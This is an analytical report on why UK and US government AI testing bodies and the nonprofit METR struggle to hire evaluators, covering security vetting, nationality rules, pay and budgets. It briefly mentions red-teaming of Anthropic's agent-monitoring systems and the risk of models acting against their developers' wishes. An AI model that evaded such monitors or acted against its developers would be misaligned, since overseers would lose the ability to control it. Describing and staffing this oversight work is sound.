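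In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. If CAISI has about 30 staff, the three are about a tenth of them and a larger share of its experienced managers.

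Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An engineer who shared that fear might prefer METR or AISI. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which might attract people who want to influence policy. Applications don't yet show which effect is stronger, because all six of CAISI's teams had stopped hiring before the plan became public.

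## Whom do security vetting and nationality rules exclude?

Nationality, too little time living in the country, and vetting that takes months or requires people to disclose more than they want to can each keep a good engineer out of government model testing. A British engineer who has spent seven of the past ten years at an AI company in California meets every UK nationality rule, but has probably lived abroad too long for AISI's most sensitive posts. An Indian engineer who has spent ten years in London has lived in the UK long enough for those posts, but her nationality excludes her unless she becomes a British citizen. An American at OpenAI can apply for CAISI's general evaluation posts, but not for those that require an existing security clearance, which he has probably never had a reason to get.

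### Why testing a model can require clearance

Most evaluation work involves no secrets. Inspect is open source, and engineers build sandboxes, connect scaffolds and calculate standard errors in much the same way whatever the tasks contain.

Deciding what to test can involve secret information. A realistic hacking test should resemble what hostile states do now, and much of what governments know about that comes from intelligence. CAISI advertised for a cyber specialist to map AI evaluations onto the tactics of real adversaries and brief senior national security officials. In chemistry and biology, testing whether a model can help make a weapon requires an answer key, and a good one could itself help someone make the weapon. The institutes also work with agencies that routinely handle classified material. AISI's cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and CAISI's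 Applied Systems team writes reports for American intelligence agencies.

An evaluator can keep much of the engineering separate from the secret tasks. An engineer without clearance can build the environment and test it on harmless tasks, and a cleared specialist can then add the secret ones. Inspect suits this arrangement because it keeps tasks separate from the scaffold and the sandbox. This works less well when a run fails, because whoever reads the transcript of a secret task to find out why needs both clearance and engineering skill.

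CAISI's hiring notices roughly follow this division. It listed no clearance requirement for a job building and running evaluations of biological AI models, including the software and statistics. It required a current clearance for the job leading its chemical and biological evaluations of language models, because the duties needed "immediate access to classified intelligence".

### What the UK levels check

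The UK government has one basic screening standard and three main levels of clearance above it. The table is based on the official guide *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024.

| Level | Main checks | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history, recent criminal record | Ordinary government information |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, plus a questionnaire, full criminal record and MI5 records | People, places and information that terrorists might target |
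| Security Check (SC) | CTC checks, plus credit history | Regular access to SECRET material; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET material |

Every UK civil servant has to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which is not a security clearance. People who have recently moved to the UK can usually pass it, since the employer may ask for police certificates from abroad.

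For many technical posts, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for little more than a Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check. Its Core Technology team, which builds Inspect, requires BPSS and has "a strong preference" for people eligible for Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance, according to AISI. The same terms apply to the cyber and autonomy team, whose work includes testing models such as Claude Mythos Preview before release, according to AISI's open invitation to applicants. An engineer can therefore test the hacking abilities of an unreleased model for the British government without formal clearance. AISI does not explain its preference for CTC, but the reason may be the location of its London office in Whitehall, since CTC covers unescorted access to places at particular risk of attack.

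Some AISI teams have stricter vetting and nationality rules than others. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, for a July 2026 post securing the platform on which researchers run evaluations, required SC clearance but did not restrict applications to UK nationals. The *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advert reserves the post for UK nationals, including dual nationals, and requires SC and possibly DV clearance. Its duties mostly involve Python, cloud systems and Kubernetes, which the Core Technology team also uses, so the chemical and biological subject matter is the most likely reason for the stricter rules.

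The advert is also confusing because, further down, it includes AISI's standard statement that the institute may be able to offer roles to applicants of any nationality. A foreign engineer who read only that part could waste time on an application that AISI cannot consider.

The AI Security Institute can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors their visas, which is unusually open for a government employer. Its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's stricter ordinary nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or permission to live in Britain indefinitely.

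### How long must a candidate have lived in the UK?

Residence matters because vetting relies heavily on British records. Someone who arrived last year may have a clean British police record and credit history only because they have been in the country so briefly. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) put the period of residence needed for meaningful checks at three to ten years, depending on the level of clearance. It also stated that a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar" and left the decision to the department that needs the clearance.

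Employers set quite different residence requirements for security clearance. The Home Office normally expects five years of UK residence for SC in its digital posts, but allows exceptions. A public employer advertising on Jobsgopublic for a senior data scientist to work on cybercrime asked for UK residence in seven of the last ten years for DV, including the most recent two. AISI has published several figures of its own.

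| Source | CTC | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, careers page | 2 years or more | 2 years or more | 10 years or more |
| AISI, security engineer | Not given | 5 years | Not given |
| AISI, chem-bio software engineer | Not given | 5 years | About 10 years |
| AISI, chem-bio expression of interest | Not given | Not given | 5 of the last 10 years, with 12 months in a row |
| Home Office, digital posts | Not given | 5 years | Not given |
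| Jobsgopublic, cybercrime data scientist | Not given | Not given | 7 of the last 10 years, including the last 2 |

AISI's careers page says Security Check (SC) clearance "usually" requires two years of UK residence, while its adverts say "normally" five. Both can be true if AISI sometimes accepts less than the standard period, but an engineer who has lived in London for three years cannot tell which applies. For Developed Vetting (DV), the careers page is stricter than the chemical and biological team's own notice. Someone who had lived in Britain for six of the past ten years would rule herself out after reading the careers page, although the notice makes her eligible to apply for vetting. The notice also makes DV a condition of the team's posts, while the team's software engineer advert says only that AISI may require it. Agreeing on one set of figures would take AISI almost no effort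 and might bring in a few more applicants.

AISI's stated preference for CTC also puts newcomers to Britain at a disadvantage in a close contest, because an engineer who moves to London on a visa sponsored by AISI will usually be ineligible for CTC for two years. How much the preference matters in practice is unclear. AISI has still hired people from abroad, such as Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, into important jobs.

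### The US rule is citizenship

CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST. Green card holders have the right to live and work in the United States permanently, but they cannot work at CAISI, including at its San Francisco office, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

Every recruit then goes through a suitability check, which is separate from a security clearance. The check assesses whether someone's record and conduct make them fit for federal employment, while a clearance allows a person to see classified information. CAISI's February notice for the Frontier Assessment team listed the suitability check among its conditions, but not a clearance. An American with no government background could therefore apply to test models there, though the centre might still ask some staff to get a clearance later.

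CAISI required a current TS/SCI clearance for its cyber specialist and for the leader of its chemical and biological evaluations. TS/SCI means Top Secret with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that agencies show only to people they have approved for that subject.

CAISI asked for a "current" TS/SCI clearance, so candidates had to hold one already. For a post protecting its own research from theft, NIST asked only that candidates be "able to obtain and maintain" TS/SCI, which lets it choose someone first and clear them afterwards. Nobody can apply for a clearance without an employer or agency to sponsor them, so CAISI's requirement mostly limits the field to people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, other government departments and their contractors. CAISI had some reason to be strict, because the appointment lasts four years at most and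 a recruit without clearance could spend a good part of the first year waiting for it.

British policy is nearly the opposite. Under the Cabinet Office's rules, applicants should not need an existing clearance except for short-term posts that an employer must fill urgently. AISI sponsors the successful candidate's clearance for every post advertised above that requires SC or DV.

### How long and how intrusive is the vetting?

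The British government no longer gives useful figures on how long vetting takes. When asked in November 2025 for the average times for CTC, SC and DV clearances, Jarvis, the responsible minister, said that United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting body, was meeting its targets, but he gave no averages (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*). In April 2026, he repeated that UKSV was on target and said that publishing detailed figures could harm national security (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*).

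He did not give the targets either. UKSV aimed to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, according to a 2023 report by the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog. UKSV reviews its targets regularly, so the current ones may be different. In 2022 it completed only 7% of DV cases on time in April and 15% of CTC and SC cases on time in September. It then took on more staff, and by the spring of 2024 new cases at all three levels were back within the agreed times, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament.

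If the 2023 targets still hold, SC adds less delay than many engineers' notice periods. DV can delay a start for longer. UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* advises applicants not to leave their current job until they have clearance and a start date. A candidate who follows that advice and has a three-month notice period might not start until about six months after submitting the forms, even if UKSV meets its 95-day target. An employer that accepts the risk can shorten this by appointing someone conditionally while the checks continue.

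American waits are longer on average. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published the agency's latest figures for defence contractors around September 2026. Government-wide figures come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruitment blog post that compares successive official reports.

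| Clearance | Cases covered | Average time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Whole government, early fiscal 2026 report | 92 days |
| Top Secret | Whole government, early fiscal 2026 report | 205 days |
| Secret | Defence contractors, latest figure | 197 days |
| Top Secret | Defence contractors, latest figure | 243 days |

CAISI's recruits are federal employees, so the government-wide figures are probably the better guide, though they are older. Jones points out that officials first published a figure of 104 days for Secret clearances, then changed it to 92 without mentioning the revision. For contractors, more than half of the Top Secret wait, 126 days, comes after the investigation, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

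The official figures for the investigation stage look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for the group that includes Top Secret cases, down from a peak of 157. But the council, which oversees vetting reform, counts only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA's contractor figure, which includes the slow ones, is 97 days. If both figures described the same cases, the slowest tenth would take an average of

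(97 − 0.9 × 60) / 0.1 = 430 days.

They describe slightly different cases, so they only roughly indicate how long the slowest ones take. This matters for AI engineers because many have studied or worked abroad or have close relatives in other countries, which can slow an investigation.

The council estimates that about 80% of federal workers start before their vetting is complete, after a preliminary decision based on fingerprints and other quick checks, although only about half of agencies supplied data. A new engineer could work on unclassified evaluations while waiting, but not in a post for which CAISI requires a current clearance from the start.

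Some people may object to the questions more than to the wait. A British DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers money, family, foreign travel, past drug use and general political views. The candidate must supply bank and credit card statements for the past three months, and the investigator reviews any finances shared with a partner. UKSV tells applicants that embarrassing facts seldom matter but that lying about them does. An engineer with an offer from an AI company can earn much more there without disclosing any of this. Applicants who have not yet received a job offer also have no right to appeal against a refusal, and UKSV may be unable to tell them the reason.

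### What the June 2026 executive order changed

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that moved part of model testing into classified work. He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days (until 1 August) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not address clearances for the staff who run the tests.

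Engineers will presumably need clearance to write or read the classified benchmarks. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it does not make government testing for chemistry, biology or the risk of losing control of a model secret. Engineers without clearance can also keep building the software that runs the tests.

The order gives CAISI a small part. The departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but Trump did not name CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still thought the new process might build on CAISI's voluntary testing, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. If that happens, CAISI will need more engineers with clearances. If the NSA instead uses its own staff, who already have clearances, the order could take away some of CAISI's most interesting work without changing its hiring standards. CAISI has stopped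 hiring, so it has no job postings that could indicate which outcome is more likely.

An agency also cannot recruit for a particular test within the 30-day window, because a Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes 243 days on the latest average, about eight times as long. It therefore needs cleared evaluators on staff before it knows which model they will test. Even then, it may not be able to use them all, because the order also subjects access to "insider-risk" protections, and developers could push for protections that limit how many people get access.

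### How much smaller does the pool become?

Neither institute appears to publish its applicants' nationalities, and nobody seems to have counted evaluation engineers by nationality, so this estimate rests on assumed figures. If 1,000 people in the United States could do CAISI's work and 40% to 80% of them are citizens, the citizenship rule leaves 400 to 800 candidates.

The share who hold a clearance is easier to estimate. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA continuously monitors about 984,000 contractor staff, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled in its main monitoring programme. That implies about 3.9 million people enrolled, or a little over 2% of a labour force of about 170 million. Many of them have only a Secret clearance or none at all, since the programme also covers some other positions of trust. But people with technical skills may be more likely than average to have worked for the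 government, so the table also includes a case in which 10% of the qualified citizens hold TS/SCI.

| Citizens among 1,000 qualified people | Can apply for an ordinary CAISI post | Can apply if 2% hold TS/SCI | Can apply if 10% hold TS/SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 40 |
| 60% | 600 | 12 | 60 |
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 80 |

Under any of these assumptions, requiring an existing clearance excludes a much larger share of the remaining candidates than the citizenship rule does. The share who already hold a clearance depends on the skill. Military and intelligence agencies train many of the best American hackers, so it could be well above 10% for CAISI's cyber specialist role, but close to zero among people who learned elicitation at an AI company.

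Suppose 1,000 people in Britain could do AISI's work, half of them are British, and four in five of those have lived there long enough for DV. Almost all 1,000 could apply for an ordinary technical post. About 500 could apply for a post reserved for British nationals if AISI ignored residence, and 400 if it also required DV. These proportions are invented too, but AISI would have several hundred candidates even for its most restricted jobs because it arranges the clearance itself. It can also recruit from other countries for ordinary posts, so the pool for those would be larger than 1,000.

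Clearance convincingly explains difficulty in filling CAISI's TS/SCI posts, and partly explains it for AISI's chemical and biological team. American defence contractors compete hard for people who already hold high clearances. Clearance explains little about recruitment for AISI's cyber or Core Technology teams, or for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, where citizenship is the stricter condition. The chemical and biological software engineer post, one of four open at AISI on 12 October 2026, was a reserved post.

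Other British employers require stricter vetting and pay less. The Alan Turing Institute wanted its engineer for agent evaluations to be eligible for SC clearance and paid about a third of AISI's top salary. It required eligibility for DV clearance for another security post. Outside government, the conditions can be looser even for similar work. An employer advertising on ClearanceJobs for an AI evaluations research associate preferred, but did not require, US citizens who could get a clearance.

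## Do independent evaluators such as METR find recruitment easier?

METR still struggles to find people, its chief executive, Barnes, told Business Insider in 2026, even though it can hire foreign engineers, set salaries without a finance ministry's approval, and let staff test unreleased models without security clearances. It had around 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard. That makes it about as large as CAISI, which has to follow all the federal rules, and no more than a third the size of AISI.

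### What METR pays

| Advertised | Post at METR | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| 2024 | Another technical post | $209,000–$555,000 |
| 2025 | Senior software engineer | $240,558–$318,138 |
| December 2025 | Research lead | $250,000–$450,000 |
| March 2026 | Technical staff, research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| June 2026 | Cloud engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |
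| June 2026 | Technical staff, mainly to run evaluations | $285,548–$503,116 |
| August 2026 | Investigator of AI incidents | $402,048–$578,583 |
| October 2026 | Security engineer | about $328,000–$579,000 |

These jobs differ too much to show a clear trend in pay. In 2024 METR offered research engineers up to $420,000 and research scientists less, but it also advertised a technical post at up to $555,000, more than it offered for most jobs two years later. Minimum salaries rose more steadily. The minimum in METR's 2025 *Senior Software Engineer* advert was higher than any of the three minimums from 2024. Some of that rise may have come from METR seeking more experienced people rather than paying more for the same experience.

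In March 2026, METR advertised its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* post at $250,000 to $450,000, the same range as its *Research Stream Lead* advert three months earlier. By June, METR had raised the salary range on what appears to be the same listing by 14% at the bottom and 12% at the top.

METR had also changed the job since March, when it wanted researchers to measure models' abilities and study how well people can monitor them. By June it was mainly hiring for the team that runs its evaluations, where software engineering matters more than research science. METR was therefore offering evaluation engineers at least as much as it had offered researchers in March.

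METR offered even more for security skills. The top salary in its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* advert is $578,583, exactly 15% above the June maximum. Both ends of the range in its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advert are also 15% above the June figures. Either METR raised its whole pay scale by 15% over the summer, or it pays a fixed premium for security experience.

METR's minimum of $285,548 in June was about 45% more than CAISI's maximum of $197,200 and, at the exchange rate used earlier, about 48% more than AISI's top technical salary. METR also compares well with AI companies on salary alone. Its range for a cloud engineer was higher at both ends than the $255,000 to $405,000 that OpenAI advertised in July for a similar job. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with the top AI companies, and it will consider paying very experienced researchers well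 above the advertised range.

The companies offer shares on top of salary, which METR cannot do. If a company paid a salary of $350,000 and added shares worth $300,000 a year, the total would be about $147,000 more than METR's highest June salary. METR's other benefits are good but don't make up the difference. For example, it matches an employee's pension savings up to 8% of salary, or about $22,800 a year at its lowest June salary.

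### Hiring from abroad

METR can consider people whom CAISI's citizenship rule excludes. The usual route is the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Most companies must enter an annual lottery for a limited number of new H-1B places, but nonprofit research organisations are exempt and can apply at any time of year. METR tells applicants that it can "likely" sponsor such a visa.

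The exemption may also help METR keep staff. Someone who gets an H-1B through an exempt employer normally has to go through the lottery before moving to a company that isn't exempt. A foreign engineer at METR with an offer from OpenAI might therefore have to wait months for the next lottery, and then might not be selected. But a candidate who wants to keep her options open may see this restriction as a reason to go straight to a company like OpenAI.

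METR is outside the H-1B lottery but is still subject to the $100,000 payment that President Trump imposed on new H-1B petitions in September 2025. His proclamation made no general exception for nonprofits, although the homeland security secretary can waive the payment in the national interest. That October, immigration officials said the payment applied mainly to workers outside the United States, so a foreign student already in the country who switched to an H-1B would usually not owe it.

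For METR, the payment makes hiring from London much more expensive than hiring a foreign graduate from Berkeley. It equals 35% of METR's lowest June salary, but it is made only once, and METR could afford it for a few exceptional people. The proclamation was due to lapse after 12 months unless Trump extended it. METR was offering to sponsor visas before and after that date, so the payment did not completely stop it from recruiting foreigners.

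Location probably excludes more people than the visa rules do. METR expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. It helps with moving costs, but an engineer with a family in London or Washington may still prefer AISI or a job nearer home.

### Access and publication

METR's engineers work with models that the public cannot use, including early, unfinished versions, and see how AI companies operate. Under an agreement with Anthropic, six METR researchers have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff and unusual freedom to publish. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether the removal was justified, according to UA.News. A middle tier of evaluators can also publish without Anthropic's approval, but they have less access.

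METR's *Updates* page lists 14 items between February and early November 2026, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and evaluations of new models. CAISI's public reports on AI models stopped that summer. This difference matters to a researcher whose next job may depend on published work.

METR cannot match the AI companies' computing power. It doesn't train frontier models, so an engineer who wants to learn how frontier training runs work has to join a company that does them. To run existing models, METR relies heavily on free access from their developers, who have been generous with it but could reduce it.

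### Why good pay has not produced enough capacity

METR says that important decision-makers use its results, but that it still lacks the scale, reliability and speed for a formal role in regulation. A regulator would want results by a fixed date for every model the rules cover, which would require many more assessments than METR now produces. Its updates page lists eight assessments of named developers between March and early November, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI, though it omits METR's risk assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

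METR has grown quickly for its size. It had about 20 people when it advertised for a senior software engineer in 2025, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026. By September it reportedly had around 35. At the April-to-September pace of about one extra person a month, METR would need more than five years to reach 100 staff.

METR's funding has grown faster than its workforce. METR says it received $17 million in 2024 as its share of a $38 million award with RAND, a research organisation. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which is seven times CAISI's annual appropriation. It did not say how many years the money has to last.

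The middle of METR's June pay range for technical staff is about $394,000. Paying that to the 25 technical staff on its website would cost roughly $9.9 million a year, so $71 million would cover their salaries for about seven years. Paying 100 people that much would cost roughly $39.4 million a year, and the money would last less than two years even if METR spent nothing on computing, offices or operations staff. METR can easily afford another ten engineers, but it would need much more money to reach AISI's size at these salaries.

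In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting "to some degree", especially as pay at AI companies soared. In the later interview, she said the problem was talent, not money. METR had probably raised much of the $71 million by then, which helps reconcile the two statements. If the companies raise their pay again, money could limit METR's recruiting again.

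The same post gives a likely reason why high salaries have not solved the problem. METR has to judge AI companies' arguments about the safety of their own models, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies train them. Barnes therefore wants people who might otherwise work at those companies. Few people know enough about training, and those who do already have very good offers. AISI employs over 100 technical staff even though its top salary is only about two-thirds of METR's June minimum, partly because it can also recruit people for whom its pay is a large rise. It has also had a large government budget for longer, so its larger staff doesn't show that it finds each hire easier.

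METR is also selective. It asks for at least eight years' experience for its cloud post and seven for its security post. Candidates for the 2025 software job went through two rounds of paid tests and interviews, then three programming sessions with team members. METR's current process usually includes some mix of tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. An older notice described trials of one to four weeks, so METR seems to have made the process easier for people with jobs. It could perhaps fill posts sooner by accepting beginners, but its senior staff would have to spend time training them.

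The two posts METR advertised in March were still open in June, and its *Member of Technical Staff* advert was still online three months after it first appeared. This fits Barnes's account but doesn't prove it, since one advert can lead to several hires.

METR keeps taking on work that needs more people. In March 2026, one staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. That autumn, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI. METR now wants investigators who can spend up to several weeks inside a company after an incident, probably with one to four colleagues. A team of five would be a fifth of the technical staff listed on its website, and six of its researchers already have access at Anthropic.

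After assessing the four companies, METR argued that, for the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, reviewing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing each model when it is released. Regular reviews may be more efficient and would let METR plan its staffing further ahead, but they would not reduce the number of skilled people each review needs.

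Working without security vetting also has a drawback, because METR has to persuade companies and governments that their secrets are safe with it. It does this partly by hiring engineers to protect its own systems. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and attackers later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The security engineer it advertised for in October would fix such weaknesses and build the barriers that contain the agents under test. Some of METR's most expensive new posts will therefore make its testing safer without adding many evaluations.

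### Who pays the other evaluators?

An evaluator that charged AI companies could pay its staff more, but it would then depend on the companies it judges. METR refuses such fees, and it no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes had written in her forum post that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Employees of the leading companies are often wealthy and interested in AI risk, so the stricter rule probably costs METR a good deal of money.

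Refusing fees costs METR less at the moment. If Anthropic paid the salaries of the six METR researchers with access to its systems, at the middle of the June range, METR would save about $2.4 million a year. That is small compared with $71 million in commitments, and accepting it would make METR's findings about Anthropic much easier to dismiss. METR is still not fully independent, because it accepts free computing credits. The Indian Express says METR gets them in exchange for help with testing, which makes them look rather like payment in kind.

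Irregular, which worked with AISI on computing budgets, is a commercial company that sells its services to AI developers. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Such a company can offer staff shares, which METR can't, and it can expand when developers order more tests. But its investors will expect a profit, and a developer that dislikes its results can hire another evaluator.

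Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI models behave, is closer to METR's position because it cannot offer shares either and the companies with the highest pay are nearby. Apollo Research recruits in London, where METR's salaries would be exceptionally high and AISI is an obvious rival for staff. Neither Apollo nor AISI would require an engineer to have American work authorisation.

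### Moving between companies, evaluators and governments

Nobody seems to have counted how many people move between these employers, so the public evidence consists of individual cases. Barnes at METR, Geoffrey Irving at AISI and, very briefly, Collin Burns at CAISI all came from leading AI companies. So some experts do leave these companies for testing bodies, but all three were unusually senior.

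Leaving a company can cause problems that a higher salary doesn't solve. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any conflict of interest with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement with a clause against disparaging the company, which was awkward because her job is to publish faults in its models. She later understood from legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and in May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it would release them from such clauses.

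The most direct criticism of METR's independence concerns personal ties. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

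The objection about staffing is hard to dispute, since METR says much the same about its own capacity. The objection about independence is only partly right, because METR publishes criticism of Anthropic's systems and Anthropic has given up the right to block it. But the ties that worry Gyges probably also help METR recruit. Its office is close to the AI companies, and the people who best understand frontier models tend to have worked with, lived with or befriended people who build them. If METR adopted an auditor's rules on personal ties, it would have to turn away some of the candidates it most wants, or keep them off the assessments where they would be most useful.

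## What has been tried or proposed to fill the posts, and does it work?

Most of the published remedies are for CAISI, which has the smallest budget and the strictest hiring rules of the three main testing bodies. AISI's technical allowance has probably helped it recruit, but AISI also has far more money than CAISI and can hire foreign nationals. METR pays more than either and is still short of staff.

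### A bigger budget for CAISI

H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, has got further than any other proposal. The June draft, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would put CAISI into law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. On 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of that year's Commerce Department spending bill.

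The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, the reason was that a bill could not exceed a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. The science committee did accept amendments that would give CAISI more work without more money, including work on standards for agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

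None of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. H.R. 9363 will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democratic control may not hurt the bill's chances much, since Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million.

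IFP's cost model makes it possible to turn these budgets into numbers of people. IFP allows $350,000 a year for each employee, of which $195,200 is salary. It adds 10% for overheads, then a further 10% for contractors and 8% for computing, so each employee costs

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $454,300 a year.

At that rate, CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 would fund 33 people, which matches the upper estimate of its staff. The table shows the same calculation for the other budgets, except the Federation of American Scientists' plan, which has its own staffing figure.

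| Budget | Amount per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation alone | $10 million | 22 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | 57 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | 185 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 220 |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff |

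H.R. 9363 would pay for about 11 more people than CAISI could afford in 2026. The limited centre IFP describes could run basic evaluations and set basic standards, but its staff would have little time to work with companies or foreign institutes. IFP thinks the Commerce Department could find some of the extra money without waiting for Congress, because NIST's leaders have wide discretion over about 70% of its $1.1 billion research account. They would have to take the money from other NIST laboratories, which would presumably object.

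The largest plan is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that proposes a centre called "CAISI+". Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million. The centre would have its own computing facility, secure enough to hold the weights of companies' models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Evaluators could use the weights to run tests that are impossible through a company's ordinary connection, but holding them would also make the centre a target for foreign spies.

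Under the memo's plan, CAISI+ would hire 80 to 150 technical staff within 18 months, or roughly four to eight a month. AISI, with a large budget and fewer restrictions on nationality, took about three years to reach 100, and METR has recently grown by about one person a month. CAISI+ would have to hire faster than either while recruiting only American citizens, and some of the work would require security clearances, so it might have the funding long before it could fill the posts.

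A bigger budget would not force anyone to act on CAISI's findings either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, a little better. Transformer suggests that a legal basis might attract recruits by making the centre more stable, but the June draft would limit that stability by expiring five years after becoming law. The draft would also allow, but not require, the director to publish evaluations, so CAISI's public reports could remain on hold.

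### Paying a few experts more

H.R. 9363 would also let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual federal hiring and pay rules. The secretary could pay them up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000 in 2026. That is about $93,000 above the current ceiling and slightly more than the minimum METR offered technical staff in June. Paying all 15 the new maximum instead of the current one would add about $1.4 million a year, or 7% of the proposed budget.

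This would help most with senior engineers, where federal pay is furthest behind. But the draft sets a limit of 15 people, who would have to cover cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and foreign models. The draft is also badly worded. The limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the centre's general power to hire. A strict reader could conclude that CAISI may have only 15 new employees of any kind. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it, again because he did not know the right number.

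The America First Policy Institute proposes something similar for the whole government. Its "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them extra. The institute modelled the idea on a power the Pentagon has had since 2003. CAISI might gain less from this than from its own bill, because it would have to share the 20 places with the Commerce Department's other bureaus if Congress counted the whole department as one agency.

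The government may already be able to pay more without a new law. The institute points out that agencies can offer annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, provided total pay stays below a higher limit, which was $250,600 in 2025. If NIST gave such a bonus to an engineer earning $197,200, she would receive

$197,200 × 1.25 = $246,500.

That is only $8,500 less than the lowest salary in OpenAI's July advert for a software engineer. CAISI's small budget probably explains better than the law why it does not advertise such salaries.

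None of these measures addresses the requirement to sell shares. The America First Policy Institute lists this requirement as a reason AI experts stay away, but its pay proposal would leave the conflict-of-interest rules unchanged.

### Short terms and borrowed staff

At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, told Obernolte that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more elsewhere. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Someone who would never want a government career might accept two years of lower pay for the experience or to serve the public. CAISI's four-year posts already work somewhat like this.

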